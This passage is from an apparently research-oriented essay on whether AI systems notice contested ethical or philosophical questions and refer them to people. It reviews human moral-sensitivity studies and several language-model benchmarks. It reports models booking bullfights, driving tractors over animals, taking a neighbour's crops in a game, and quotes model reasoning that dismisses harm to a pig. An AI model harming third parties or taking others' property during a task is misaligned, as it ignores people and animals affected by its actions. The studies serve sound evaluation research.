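The more common reason is doubt about the 97%. Suppose 39 philosophers would take both boxes and 31 would take one, in line with the percentages in the PhilPapers survey, and each is 97% sure. Then 44% of them are wrong if taking both boxes is correct, and 56% are wrong if taking one is correct, though each puts the chance of error at 3%. An engineer can correct a character reader's confidence by comparing its guesses with the printed page, but there is no record of correct answers for Newcomb's problem.

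Accurate confidence doesn't help a generalist notice a hidden philosophical commitment. The health agency's assistant may be rightly sure that it applied the formula correctly, and so never refer the case.

A rule that refers cases by topic catches confident mistakes only if the system recognizes the topic. The system must also judge whether the philosophical question matters to the case, or it will refer every meeting-room booking made by two copies of the same model. Cancer guidelines combine fixed criteria with advice for uncertain cases. A GP refers a mole that scores three points, and NICE also advises GPs to consider contacting a specialist if they are unsure whether a referral is needed. A system could likewise refer a case if it falls under a listed dispute or if the system is unsure. The list would protect against confident mistakes on familiar topics, and referring when unsure would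 give some protection on unfamiliar ones.

### Does judging one's competence take the same skill as the task?

Referral by confidence is unlikely to work well if the systems that are worst at philosophy are also the worst at knowing it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that in many fields, people need the same skills to judge whether they have done well as they need to do well. For example, a person who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't use them to find errors in their own sentences.

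Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how they compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. In one experiment, some students then received brief training in logic, and those who had done badly lowered their estimates of their original performance. This fits the idea that they had lacked the skill to see their mistakes.

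Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if poor performers had no special lack of insight. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate themselves by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underestimate themselves by 27.5. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller (2002) similarly attributed the original results to people's tendency to rate themselves above average, combined with regression to the mean. Some people land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck on the test, so their estimates will tend to be higher than their scores.

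Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) analysed the intelligence scores and self-estimates of 929 people using methods meant to avoid this problem. They found little sign that less able people judged themselves less accurately, and concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) found some support for the original claim. In their model of people's answers on grammar and logic tests, low performers were worse at telling whether they had got a question right.

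This debate matters less for AI referral than it may seem, because neither side thinks self-assessment is very accurate. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's estimates of their abilities and their performance, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chow's rule requires far better estimates than that. These results are also about people, whereas developers can train an AI system's confidence directly on questions with known answers.

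Even if the strong version of Kruger and Dunning's claim is true, recognizing a philosophical question could still be easier than answering it, because someone can know that a question is disputed without being able to judge their own answer to it. A rule that refers cases by topic therefore relies much less on self-assessment.

### How many flags would be real

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, 1,000 of which depend on a contested question. Suppose also that it correctly flags 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

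| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a contested question | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Does not | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags, or about 1.9%, are real. The share for urgent cancer referrals in England is 6.0%. To match that with the same hit rate, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 1.5%. For half of its flags to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate just under 0.1%.

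GPs have an advantage because patients do much of the selection for them. People who find a lump or lose weight without explanation tend to make an appointment, so cancer is more common among the patients a GP sees for such symptoms than among the public. Nobody picks out the decisions that contain hidden commitments beforehand, so the system has to examine every decision.

Chow's rule assigns costs to both referrals and mistakes. If a referral costs 5 and a mistake costs 100, the 50,900 referrals cost 254,500 in total. Suppose that the system would get half of the contested decisions wrong without referral, and that the overseers get every one right. The 950 correct flags then prevent 475 mistakes and save 47,500, less than a fifth of what the referrals cost. The arrangement is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about 536, or 107 times as much as a referral. That may well be true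 of decisions about antibiotics, but probably not of decisions about meeting rooms.

A second check could help. Suppose another system reviews the 50,900 flags with the same hit and false-alarm rates, and its errors are independent of the first system's. It would pass on about 900 of the real cases and 2,500 false alarms, so more than a quarter of the remaining flags would be real. Missed cases would rise from 50 to almost 100. But two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same errors, so the improvement would be much smaller.

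### What makes referral work

Referral works best when specialists have told generalists what to look for. In dermatology this took decades of research. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes how the field turned experts' overall impressions of a lesion into features that others could observe. It cites a review of 40 studies, covering 22,796 lesions, that measured how well particular features indicate melanoma. Philosophers have no comparable list of cues, but they could write one, perhaps starting with cues such as a large difference in patients' ages. They would have to test the list against their own judgments, since no laboratory test can confirm that a decision contains a philosophical question.

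Doctors also find out how their referrals turned out. A biopsy shows whether a mole was melanoma, and NHS England's *Urgent suspected cancer referrals* notes that figures are available for individual GP practices on the share of referrals that prove to be cancer and the share of treated cancers found through these referrals. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms that someone investigates. Practice may also help. In studies that *Recognition of skin malignancy by general practitioners* cites, Australian GPs, who see a great deal of skin cancer, had a hit rate of 91% for skin cancer of any kind, compared with 57% for primary care clinicians in an American study. The studies differed in other ways, so experience may explain only part of the gap.

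Philosophy has much less of this feedback, because people may never discover that they missed a question. If the patient with dementia dies of pneumonia, her records will show that the agent followed a valid directive, and perhaps nobody will ask whether her present interests should have counted for more. Test cases with an answer key would partly make up for this, but only for disputes that the test writers had thought of.

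Philosophers also have neither a test nor the authority to settle a case once it reaches them. A pathologist can usually test a mole and say whether it is cancerous. A country's highest court can end a legal dispute even if its judges are divided, because everyone else has to follow its ruling. Philosophers can explain the rival views and correct mistakes about what each view implies, but two equally competent philosophers may send the health agency opposite recommendations.

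The agency's board would still have the authority to decide whether to count years or lives, and it could explain its choice to the public, as a court does. Patients and voters could then object to a policy that had previously been hidden in a formula. Referring the question to the board would therefore be useful even if nobody on it was good at philosophy, but unlike a biopsy, the referral would not show which answer was correct.

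## Tests that ask people and models to name the ethical issues

Referring ethical issues to people works only if noticing an issue and judging it are at least partly separate skills. Researchers have tested both skills, first in people and later in language models. The tests of models described here all measure prompted recognition, which is naming the ethical or philosophical issues in a case when asked to look for them. The health agency's assistant would need unprompted recognition, which is noticing such an issue during a task that doesn't mention it.

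### Moral sensitivity in people

The psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. Moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of what else one could do. Moral judgment is deciding which option is right. Moral motivation is giving that option priority over other goals, and moral character is the persistence to carry it out. Sensitivity is close to recognizing a question, and judgment is close to answering it. However, psychologists usually measure judgment by the quality of someone's moral reasoning, not by whether their answer is correct.

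Rest and his colleagues expected sensitivity and the other components to influence one another, as Jordan (2007) notes in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, a review of sensitivity tests. People can't judge an issue they haven't noticed, but someone who has thought hard about confidentiality, for example, may be quicker to see a breach of it.

The Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test is one of the oldest and most rigorous of these tests. Muriel Bebeau, Rest and Catherine Yamoor published results from it in 1985. Students observe a conversation between a dental professional and a patient, then take over the professional's role. They say what they would recommend, what concerns the patient has and why they chose their plan. Raters score how well each student recognizes ethical issues, such as whether the patient understands their condition and can afford the treatment. The students know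 that the test is about professional ethics, so it measures prompted recognition.

The researchers compared the results with scores on the Defining Issues Test, in which people read moral dilemmas and rank the considerations that might settle them. The correlation was 0.51 for first-year students and 0.24 for third-year students, the latter too low to be statistically significant. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, 26% for the first-years and 6% for the third-years.

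Random error in tests makes two skills look less closely related than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The dental test had a reliability of 0.61 for first-years and 0.78 for third-years. If the Defining Issues Test has a reliability of 0.8, the correction raises the correlation from 0.51 to about 0.73 for first-years and from 0.24 to about 0.30 for third-years. The two skills may therefore overlap a good deal in beginners.

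The third-years also scored higher on sensitivity than the first-years. Dental training may have taught them which issues to look for, regardless of how well they reason about morality in general. In five later cohorts of dental students, correlations among measures of Rest's four components ranged from −0.08 to 0.34, which also suggests that the skills are partly separate.

Professional training doesn't always improve recognition, though. *Measuring the ethical sensitivity of medical students* (Hebert, 1992) reports a test in which students from all four years at the University of Toronto read four short cases and listed the ethical issues in each. Second-years named more issues than first-years, but the numbers then fell, and fourth-years named fewer than first-years. Scores were unrelated to age or grades. In an earlier trial, students in the first three years named an average of 2.7 issues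 in cases where experts had found seven to nine. The number of technical medical issues they listed rose with each year.

Clinical training may have drawn the students' attention away from ethics, or older students may have noticed the same issues but thought them too routine to write down. Hebert also compared different students in each year, so the classes may have differed from the start. Still, the results give reason to worry that a system could get better at a job while pointing out fewer of the ethical issues in it.

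In both tests, students were told to look for ethical issues. Jordan records whether participants knew to do this in 14 tests, and in nine they did not. For example, one team told 111 television viewers that it wanted their opinions about TV news, then showed them a report on a hit-and-run accident. The viewers mentioned about five of ten general features of the story, but on average only 3.6 of 11 ethical issues and 1.7 of the six groups of people affected by them. The medical students in the earlier trial had also named only about a third of the issues, even though researchers had asked for them directly. The materials were too different to show how much asking helped, but it doesn't guarantee a full list.

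In two of the studies that Jordan reviews, people were more likely to recognize an ethical issue when its potential consequences were more serious. This is reassuring for referral, since missing an issue would do the most harm in those cases. But the effect depends on people seeing the potential harm, and the agency's formula shows only total years gained.

None of these tests can show whether noticing an ethical issue is harder than judging it, because the two skills are scored on different scales. Researchers can count how many issues on an expert's list a student missed, but they cannot say whether naming three issues out of eight is better or worse than an average score on the Defining Issues Test, which measures moral reasoning.

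### Picking out what matters in a noisy case

Most tests of language models partly identify the ethical issue for them. The writer of a typical vignette leaves out nearly all irrelevant details, uses words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking what to do. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Only 23 tested moral sensitivity, and only one of the 69 gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract the morally relevant details.

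Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether ready-made vignettes make models look better than they are. They gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to people without philosophical training. Both listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgment and said what else they would want to know. Other members of the public then compared the answers in pairs.

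The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections and 590 assessors. Four of the six models did better than the lay people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any task. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the lay answers.

For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time, 586 assessors rated three models as worse than lay people at identifying relevant features. The study estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% of comparisons with the lay answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek's model 47%. But no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons for the features it had listed or in forming a clear conclusion.

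The experiment supports the view that noticing and judging are separate skills, because some models fell behind lay people on noticing while keeping up on judging. It doesn't show which is harder, because the scores are relative to lay people. Suppose, with invented figures, that lay people notice 80% of the relevant features and a model notices 70%, but both reach a well-justified conclusion in only 40% of cases. The model would fall behind only on noticing, even though noticing was much easier for both.

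The assessors may also have found it hard to penalize a model's conclusion for something the model had missed. They judged its reasons in light of the features it had listed, and a conclusion that ignores an important fact can still follow clearly from the other facts. In a real decision, failing to notice an important fact would also affect the judgment.

Philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the tasks. This could mean that picking out moral features takes no special training, which would favour the claim, but the philosophers had no advantage in forming conclusions either. Lay assessors judged the answers and may have overlooked points that only a philosopher would appreciate. The researchers had also selected the best lay and philosophical answers for each case, so the lay answers were probably better than an ordinary person's.

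The test used only twelve cases, most of them about personal relationships. All six models are also several generations old, so current models may not have the same difficulty with irrelevant details.

### Lists that stay stable under distraction

Newer models appear to handle irrelevant details much better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 cases that GPT-5.4 wrote. The cases cover themes such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from personal relationships to public institutions.

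The researchers asked each model to list every morally relevant feature of a case. They then repeated the request with distractions added, such as a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. If a distraction makes no moral difference, a morally sensitive model should list much the same features. Comparing the two lists requires no human answer key and no other model to grade the answers.

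The researchers compared the lists using an embedding model, which turns text into a long series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar series. The similarity of two texts can range from −1 to 1. They matched each feature in one list to the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarity scores. They did this in both directions because the lists could differ in length.

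Two lists about unrelated cases still score well above zero, since both use similar language about morality. To find a floor for each model, the researchers compared its lists for 500 random pairs of unrelated cases, which gave floors from 0.57 to 0.69. When a model was given the same case with and without distractions, the average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, well above the floor for every model and every type of distraction.

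To check the measure, the researchers tried a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which they expected to be easily distracted. Some of its scores were at or below 0.61, the average floor of the eight main models. The measure can therefore detect a model that loses track of the case almost completely.

The measure may not detect a single lost feature. Suppose a model lists five features of the original case, and four reappear in a new list in slightly different words, each with a similarity of 0.85. The fifth is missing, and its closest match in the new list scores 0.6. The average for the original five features is then (4 × 0.85 + 0.6)/5 = 0.80, and the average for the four features in the new list is 0.85. Both are within the range that the researchers reported, even though the decision could depend on the missing feature. Distractions also changed the number of features that most of the models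 listed. The researchers think this reflects a change in format, but they can't rule out a change in moral content.

A stable list can also be wrong. A model that always answered "consider harm, fairness and honesty" would be perfectly stable, and so would one that missed the same important feature every time. A purchasing agent that never mentions chickens still won't mention them after an irrelevant chat about football. Kilov and colleagues accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. Their argument relies on earlier evidence that models do well on cases without distractions.

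The cases may also have been easier than those in the 2025 experiment. The researchers scored cases using a dictionary of words associated with morality and favoured those that scored highest for the intended themes, whereas in 2025 they had removed morally loaded language. The newer models may have done well partly because the cases gave them clearer cues, which the health agency's spreadsheet would not provide.

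Distractions can change a model's verdict even when a case is simple. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 short stories and images, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions given to GPT-4.1 and several small models. In cases with a clearly preferable action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made a small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose that action. When another small model, Gemma 3 4B, judged everyday behaviour, unpleasant stories made it about 48 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong.

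Shaw and colleagues also asked models to judge personal conflicts described on Reddit and explain their verdicts. The distractions shifted the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 points on average, but the moral values that the models cited did not vary significantly. This is some evidence that models' recognition of what is at stake is more robust than their judgment.

This evidence is weak, though. The researchers sorted the explanations into only five broad kinds of value, such as care and fairness, so two explanations could both appeal to care while one overlooked the person who most needed it. MORPH-1K used the same collection of stories as distractions and found stable lists, but it tested newer and mostly much larger models. The two sets of results therefore don't show that a single model would keep its list and change its verdict.

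### Small models that list as much as large ones

The most direct support for the claim comes from comparing naming considerations with writing a full moral analysis. The comparison uses MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025. For each dilemma, philosophers listed the points a good analysis should contain and said how important each one was. A model writes an analysis, and a second model checks it against every point. The best models scored only about 60% to 75%.

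In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write their own checklists, as the philosophers had done. They then had a model judge how many of the philosophers' points each checklist contained. The table shows the results for 100 dilemmas, with points weighted by importance. The first three models were frontier models, among the most capable available when they were released. The other four are small.

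| Model | Philosophers' points in its checklist | Score for its full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

On average, the frontier models beat the small ones by 15 points on full analyses but by only three on checklists, even though both tasks used the same dilemmas and the same philosophers' points. The small models were much worse at analysing a dilemma but almost as good at naming what mattered in it, which is the pattern the deference reply depends on.

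But the instructions favoured the checklists, which had to include at least 20 separate points, while a model writing an analysis may reasonably leave out a minor consideration to keep its argument clear. Zhu and Lazar make this point themselves, and conclude that the benchmark underestimated what the models knew. If so, part of the gap between the two columns comes from the format rather than a difference in difficulty.

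Generic checklists could also have scored well. Someone could write "considers the effects on everyone involved" without reading the dilemma, and the judge might match it with many of the philosophers' more specific points. One test would be to compare each model's checklist with the philosophers' points for an unrelated dilemma, as MORPH-1K does to find its floor. If a checklist for the wrong dilemma scored 70%, a score of 85% for the right one would be much less impressive.

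The judge may have been too lenient as well. For each of the philosophers' points, it checked whether any item on the model's checklist expressed the same idea, even as a negation or a bad outcome. If it wrongly accepts an item 5% of the time and these errors are independent, the chance that a 20-item checklist gets credit for a point it doesn't contain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A checklist that contained only half of the philosophers' points would then score about 82%.

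That error rate is invented, but a stricter comparison gave a much lower result. When Zhu and Lazar used an embedding model to compare checklists across 500 dilemmas, only 53.5% of the philosophers' points had a close match in the models' checklists. This method may be too strict, because it can fail to match sentences that express the same idea in different words. The share that the models found may therefore lie between the two estimates. The embedding comparison doesn't include the four small models in the table.

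The scoring also did not penalize models for irrelevant items, so a checklist of every consideration ever raised in ethics would score 100%. In the embedding comparison, 82.7% of the models' points had no close match among the philosophers'. Some of these were probably good points that the philosophers had missed. For example, in a dilemma about whether to write an article on a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist was a lifelong fan and might be biased.

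But many of the models' extra points were about how to write a good analysis. Zhu and Lazar used two methods to find points that only the models or only the philosophers raised in 100 dilemmas, and found 5,748 from 11 models and 2,542 from the philosophers. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. Only 15% concerned consequences, harm or benefit, compared with 36% of the philosophers' extra points. In the case of the band, the philosophers' checklist, unlike GPT-5.4's, included the possibility that another journalist would write the article anyway and the unfairness of punishing band members who had done nothing wrong.

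Specific points like these can determine whether a case depends on a contested question. If someone else will write the article anyway, the journalist's refusal may prevent no harm, and philosophers disagree about whether it is still wrong to take part. A checklist that includes only "harm to victims" would leave that question out.

The second half of Zhu and Lazar's paper makes the gap between the two tasks look smaller. They argue that many of the philosophers' points were too narrow to expect in most good analyses. For example, one point required an answer to explain that if a patient refused medication, it would be unclear how the therapist should proceed. GPT-5.4 broadened this point to cover the practical implications of declining medication, including for future care. After two models checked and rewrote 44% of the points in this way, the average score for full analyses rose from 70.9%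 to 89.3%.

If the original points were too narrow, the full analyses were much better than their scores suggested, and naming considerations may have been only slightly easier than using them in an analysis. If the rewriting made the points too easy to satisfy, more of the original gap may be real. The checklists might also score higher against the rewritten points, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

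Newer small models also did well on full analyses. Across all 500 dilemmas, before any rewriting, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4% and Gemma 3 4B scored 69.7%, while 11 larger models scored between 63.4% and 75.1%. So the low scores in the table may reflect how developers trained older small models to write, rather than a limit on how well small models can analyse a dilemma.

Writing a full analysis isn't the same as answering the question either. The scores measure whether an essay covers certain considerations, explains its reasoning clearly and gives helpful advice. They don't measure whether it reaches a justified view on a contested question, so an essay could score 100% and still favour the wrong side. The comparison shows that even small models know most of the considerations philosophers raise, and that listing them is easier than putting them all into an essay. It doesn't show how much harder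 it would be to settle the dispute.

### Moral features and philosophical questions

All of these tests use moral features as a stand-in for philosophical questions, but listing the features of a case is only part of recognizing a question. A model could correctly list the dementia patient's advance directive, her competence when she signed it and her present contentment. It might still not recognize that informed people disagree about whether her earlier wishes or her present interests should prevail. It could then answer the question without mentioning the disagreement.

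Conversely, many cases have moral features but contain no contested question. If someone finds a wallet with the owner's address inside, honesty and the owner's loss are relevant, but nearly everyone agrees that the finder should return it. A system that flagged every moral feature would flag this case, and it would miss some philosophical questions that aren't moral. For example, the two scheduling agents face a dispute about decision theory even if only a convenient time slot is at stake.

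A better test would use pairs of cases with the same moral features, where rival views agree about one case and disagree about the other. One such pair is the health agency's original choice and the version in which each older patient gains 12 years, and a good system should flag only the original. The similarity measure in MORPH-1K couldn't detect this difference, because the two cases should have nearly identical lists of features.

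An earlier set of questions, published in 2024 by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, comes closer to testing philosophical recognition. The questions are about Newcomb-like problems, which include cases like that of the two scheduling agents. Some have answers that all decision theorists would accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what the agent should do in cases where decision theorists disagree.

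The questions with agreed answers test whether a model can work out conditional answers, which is one of the steps in recognition. Answers to the other questions can't be marked right or wrong, but they show which side a model takes. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models expressed considerably different views, and that those with better scores on the first kind of question tended to favour evidential decision theory. This doesn't show that the theory is correct, since more capable models could share a mistake.

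Researchers can therefore test, and developers can train, a model's ability to work out what each theory recommends, even while the choice between the theories is contested. But whoever wrote each question had already recognized the case as a problem in decision theory. A scheduling agent would have to recognize this from a calendar and the fact that another company uses the same model.

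## Whether models notice ethical questions during ordinary tasks

A model that lists ethical considerations well when asked may still miss them during a task. A request to list the ethical issues in a case implies that there are some, but a booking or a purchase order doesn't, and nearly all of its instructions are about finishing the job. The caterer's agent might write a good paragraph about the moral weight of chickens if asked, yet replace the beef without mentioning them.

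Unprompted recognition is also harder to measure, because asking a model what it has noticed is itself a prompt. Researchers have mostly observed what models do instead, but harmful behavior doesn't show whether a model missed the issue or noticed it and continued anyway.

### A travel agent that books bullfights

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents avoid activities that exploit animals when nobody has mentioned animals. In its benchmark, Travel Agent Compassion, the model runs an automated booking service. It searches a fixed list of activities, checks availability and buys a ticket. For example, a customer might want an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Two of the seven options there are a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. The other five include a flamenco show and a night tour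 of the royal palace.

The benchmark has 13 such scenarios, among them elephant rides in Thailand, a marine park in Orlando and a horse race in Melbourne. The researchers tested each scenario in its original form and in three variants that swapped the prices, swapped the ratings or reversed the order of the list, so that a model wouldn't score badly just because the harmful option was cheap or came first. They ran each of the 52 versions three times on each of ten models, for 156 observations per model. The score, called the welfare rate, is the share of runs in which the agent bought a harmless ticket or refused to buy any.

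In the average scenario, 65% of the options are harmless, so an agent that chose at random would score 65%. No model scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%, and the other nine were significantly worse. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored lowest, at 19%.

The researchers then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. The agent now worked for a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches. The new prompt didn't name any activity to avoid. Welfare rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, or 48 on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The two oldest models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, gained least, reaching 54% and 58% respectively. Most of the models evidently knew which activities harm animals and used that knowledge much more once the prompt mentioned animals.

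Scores also varied widely between similar activities. The ten models' average welfare rate was 83% when the harmful option was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but 1% when it was the marine park in Orlando. The average was 45% for elephant rides in Thailand and 2% for camel rides in Morocco.

To explain this, Brazilek and colleagues used Google searches, news articles and Wikipedia to estimate what share of the public discussion of each activity concerns animal welfare. Activities with a larger share tended to have higher welfare rates, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical orderings). The total amount of discussion about welfare correlated more weakly with these rates, at 0.30, which was not statistically significant.

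Thirteen activities are too few to be strong evidence of this pattern, and the Wikipedia measure alone did as well as all three measures together. But if the pattern is real, agents mainly avoid activities that people already criticize. They would then be least reliable on disputes that few people have discussed, such as how two scheduling agents running the same model should treat each other.

### Not noticing and not acting

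The comparison with random choice may make the models look worse than they are. Brazilek and colleagues wrote the harmful option to fit the customer's request best, so an agent that looked only at fit would score close to 0%. Every model did better than that, but this doesn't prove that the models were concerned about animals, since some of the harmless options may have fitted nearly as well. The researchers acknowledge the problem and plan to find out what human travel agents would book. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 19% is unusually low for someone doing this job.

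Both versions of the system prompt also discouraged questions, because they made the agent part of a service that books without asking the customer anything further. An agent that noticed the problem with bullfighting could refuse to buy or buy a ticket to something the customer had not asked for. It had no easy way to say that some people object to bullfights and ask whether the customer still wanted to go. A model might reasonably conclude that the choice was the customer's and book the bullfight for that reason.

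For the same reason, a high welfare rate isn't evidence of good recognition. An agent that booked the flamenco show every time would score 100%, but it would have taken a side without telling the customer. The researchers decided which activities counted as harmful, and they accept that reasonable people disagree about some, such as camel trekking and horse-drawn carriages. Where people disagree, the deference reply requires the agent to flag the issue, and the benchmark gives no credit for doing so.

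The large gains from the second system prompt also have two possible explanations. Mentioning animals may have drawn the model's attention to them. But the prompt also told the model what its employer wanted, which would change the booking even if the model had noticed the bulls all along. Brazilek and colleagues similarly say that the gains may partly reflect a general ability to follow instructions.

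The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a model misses the issue, developers need to teach it what to look for, but if it notices and carries on, they need to give it permission and a reason to speak up.

The transcripts might help tell these apart. The researchers had another model read 3,120 of them for signs that the agents knew they were being tested, and it found none. They told it to ignore ordinary reasoning about animal welfare, so the audit didn't measure how often an agent considered the animals before booking. Brazilek and colleagues also describe a separate benchmark, MANTA, which scores whether a model raises animal welfare unasked when it answers an everyday question. MANTA measures noticing more directly, although it tests written answers and not actions.

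A better experiment would give a model the same booking in three versions: the ordinary task, the same task with an optional box for notes to the customer, and a direct question about whether the booking raises a disputed ethical question. The instructions would not say what to put in the box. Suppose, with invented figures, that models mentioned the bulls in 10% of ordinary tasks, 60% of tasks with the notes box and 95% of answers to the direct question. The lack of a place to comment would then account for 50 points of the 85-point gap. The other 35 points would come from models that could recognize the issue but did not raise it until someone asked.

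### When the animal is in plain view

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, removes one source of doubt by telling the model exactly which animal it is about to harm. Nine models played a farming game in which two tractors bring in corn. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model must either drive over the animal without penalty or swerve around it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel from a supply of about 200.

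Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, which damage the tractor. The models could therefore use the controls and take the prices into account, and they could have steered around the animals they drove over.

The researchers used two briefings. The neutral briefing said the team would be scored on its deliveries and teamwork. The morality briefing added a third score, for whether the model behaved as a moral agent, but did not define what counted as moral. Neither briefing mentioned animals. The table shows how often the models drove over an animal when one blocked the way, and how many of the neighbour's five crops they took per shift. It leaves out Claude Sonnet 5 because reasoning was effectively switched off during its neutral run.

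| Model | Animals driven over, neutral briefing | Animals driven over, morality briefing | Neighbour's crops taken, morality briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 0.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.6% | 0.9% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100.0% | 2.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.0% | 5.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 38.7% | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small | 92.2% | 88.8% | 4.2 |
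| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 4.3 |

The first six models can reason at length before they reply, and a general mention of morality made an enormous difference for them. This is encouraging for the deference reply, because a developer could include such a mention without knowing which ethical issues will come up. However, the briefing also made morality part of the score. In the quoted passages, models cite that criterion as a reason to consider the animal, so the briefing may have changed their goal as well as what they noticed.

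The models' written reasoning suggests that they can fail either by missing a moral question or by noticing it and carrying on. Under the neutral briefing, DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, but it found no penalty in the instructions and concluded that "there's no downside to driving over the pig". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the pig in front of it but called it "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free", and showed no sign of connecting it with a moral question. Under the morality briefing, the same model reasoned that a pig is a living creature and accepted the penalty for going around it.

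The neighbour's crops test how models handle an issue that the game doesn't explicitly raise. Every model took some of them under both briefings, and the morality briefing made no significant difference. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over only three animals in 712 encounters but took an average of three of the neighbour's five crops per shift. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the briefing affected how models treated the animals because the game presented each one as an explicit choice. Fuel use is another possible explanation. After the first delivery, fetching a crop from the neighbour's field took about 12 units of fuel, compared with 40 for the team's own field. Leaving the neighbour's crops alone therefore took about 28 extra units per crop, while sparing an animal usually took 2.

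Ordinary operating instructions can also make models less likely to follow a moral one. The original briefing included four points about how the tractor works, such as that each move uses one unit of fuel, and none of them mentioned animals. When the researchers removed this section, the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over fell from 39% to about 4%, and the share for Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 18% to about 3%. Text of the same length about the weather and other irrelevant topics had almost no effect on Gemini, so the length of the prompt was not the cause.

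Gemini's reasoning gives a rough idea of how much of this was a failure to notice. The model mentioned morality in 94% of its encounters with animals without the section on controls, and in 65% with it. When it drove on, it mentioned morality 18% of the time, which implies about 95% when it swerved. So in this model, mentioning morality and swerving nearly always went together, and most of the harm came in encounters where its reasoning didn't mention morality.

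That fits the view that noticing is the main obstacle, but the evidence comes from one model in one game. The model may also have decided first and then written reasons to match. The briefing had already mentioned morality, so the game only partly tested whether the model would notice the ethical question unprompted.

Brazilek and colleagues report that the two benchmarks rank models differently. Of the four models with results on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel-booking benchmark and worst on HarvestBench, in which models drive tractors. They say this is because the travel benchmark tests whether a model thinks of a harm that nothing points to, whereas HarvestBench tests whether it will give something up to avoid a harm it can see. The travel benchmark's scoring can't confirm that explanation, but the result shows that a developer couldn't use a good score on one benchmark to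 predict a good score on the other.

### Questions that have no answer

A contested philosophical question resembles a question that nobody can answer with the information available. In both cases, a system should sometimes point out the difficulty instead of replying confidently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions. Some questions had unknown answers, some rested on false premises or left out necessary details, and others depended on subjective interpretation.

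One study found that larger models were little better at abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train these models most heavily. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed. The decline may be because such training mostly uses problems that have answers, which would reward a model for always giving one.

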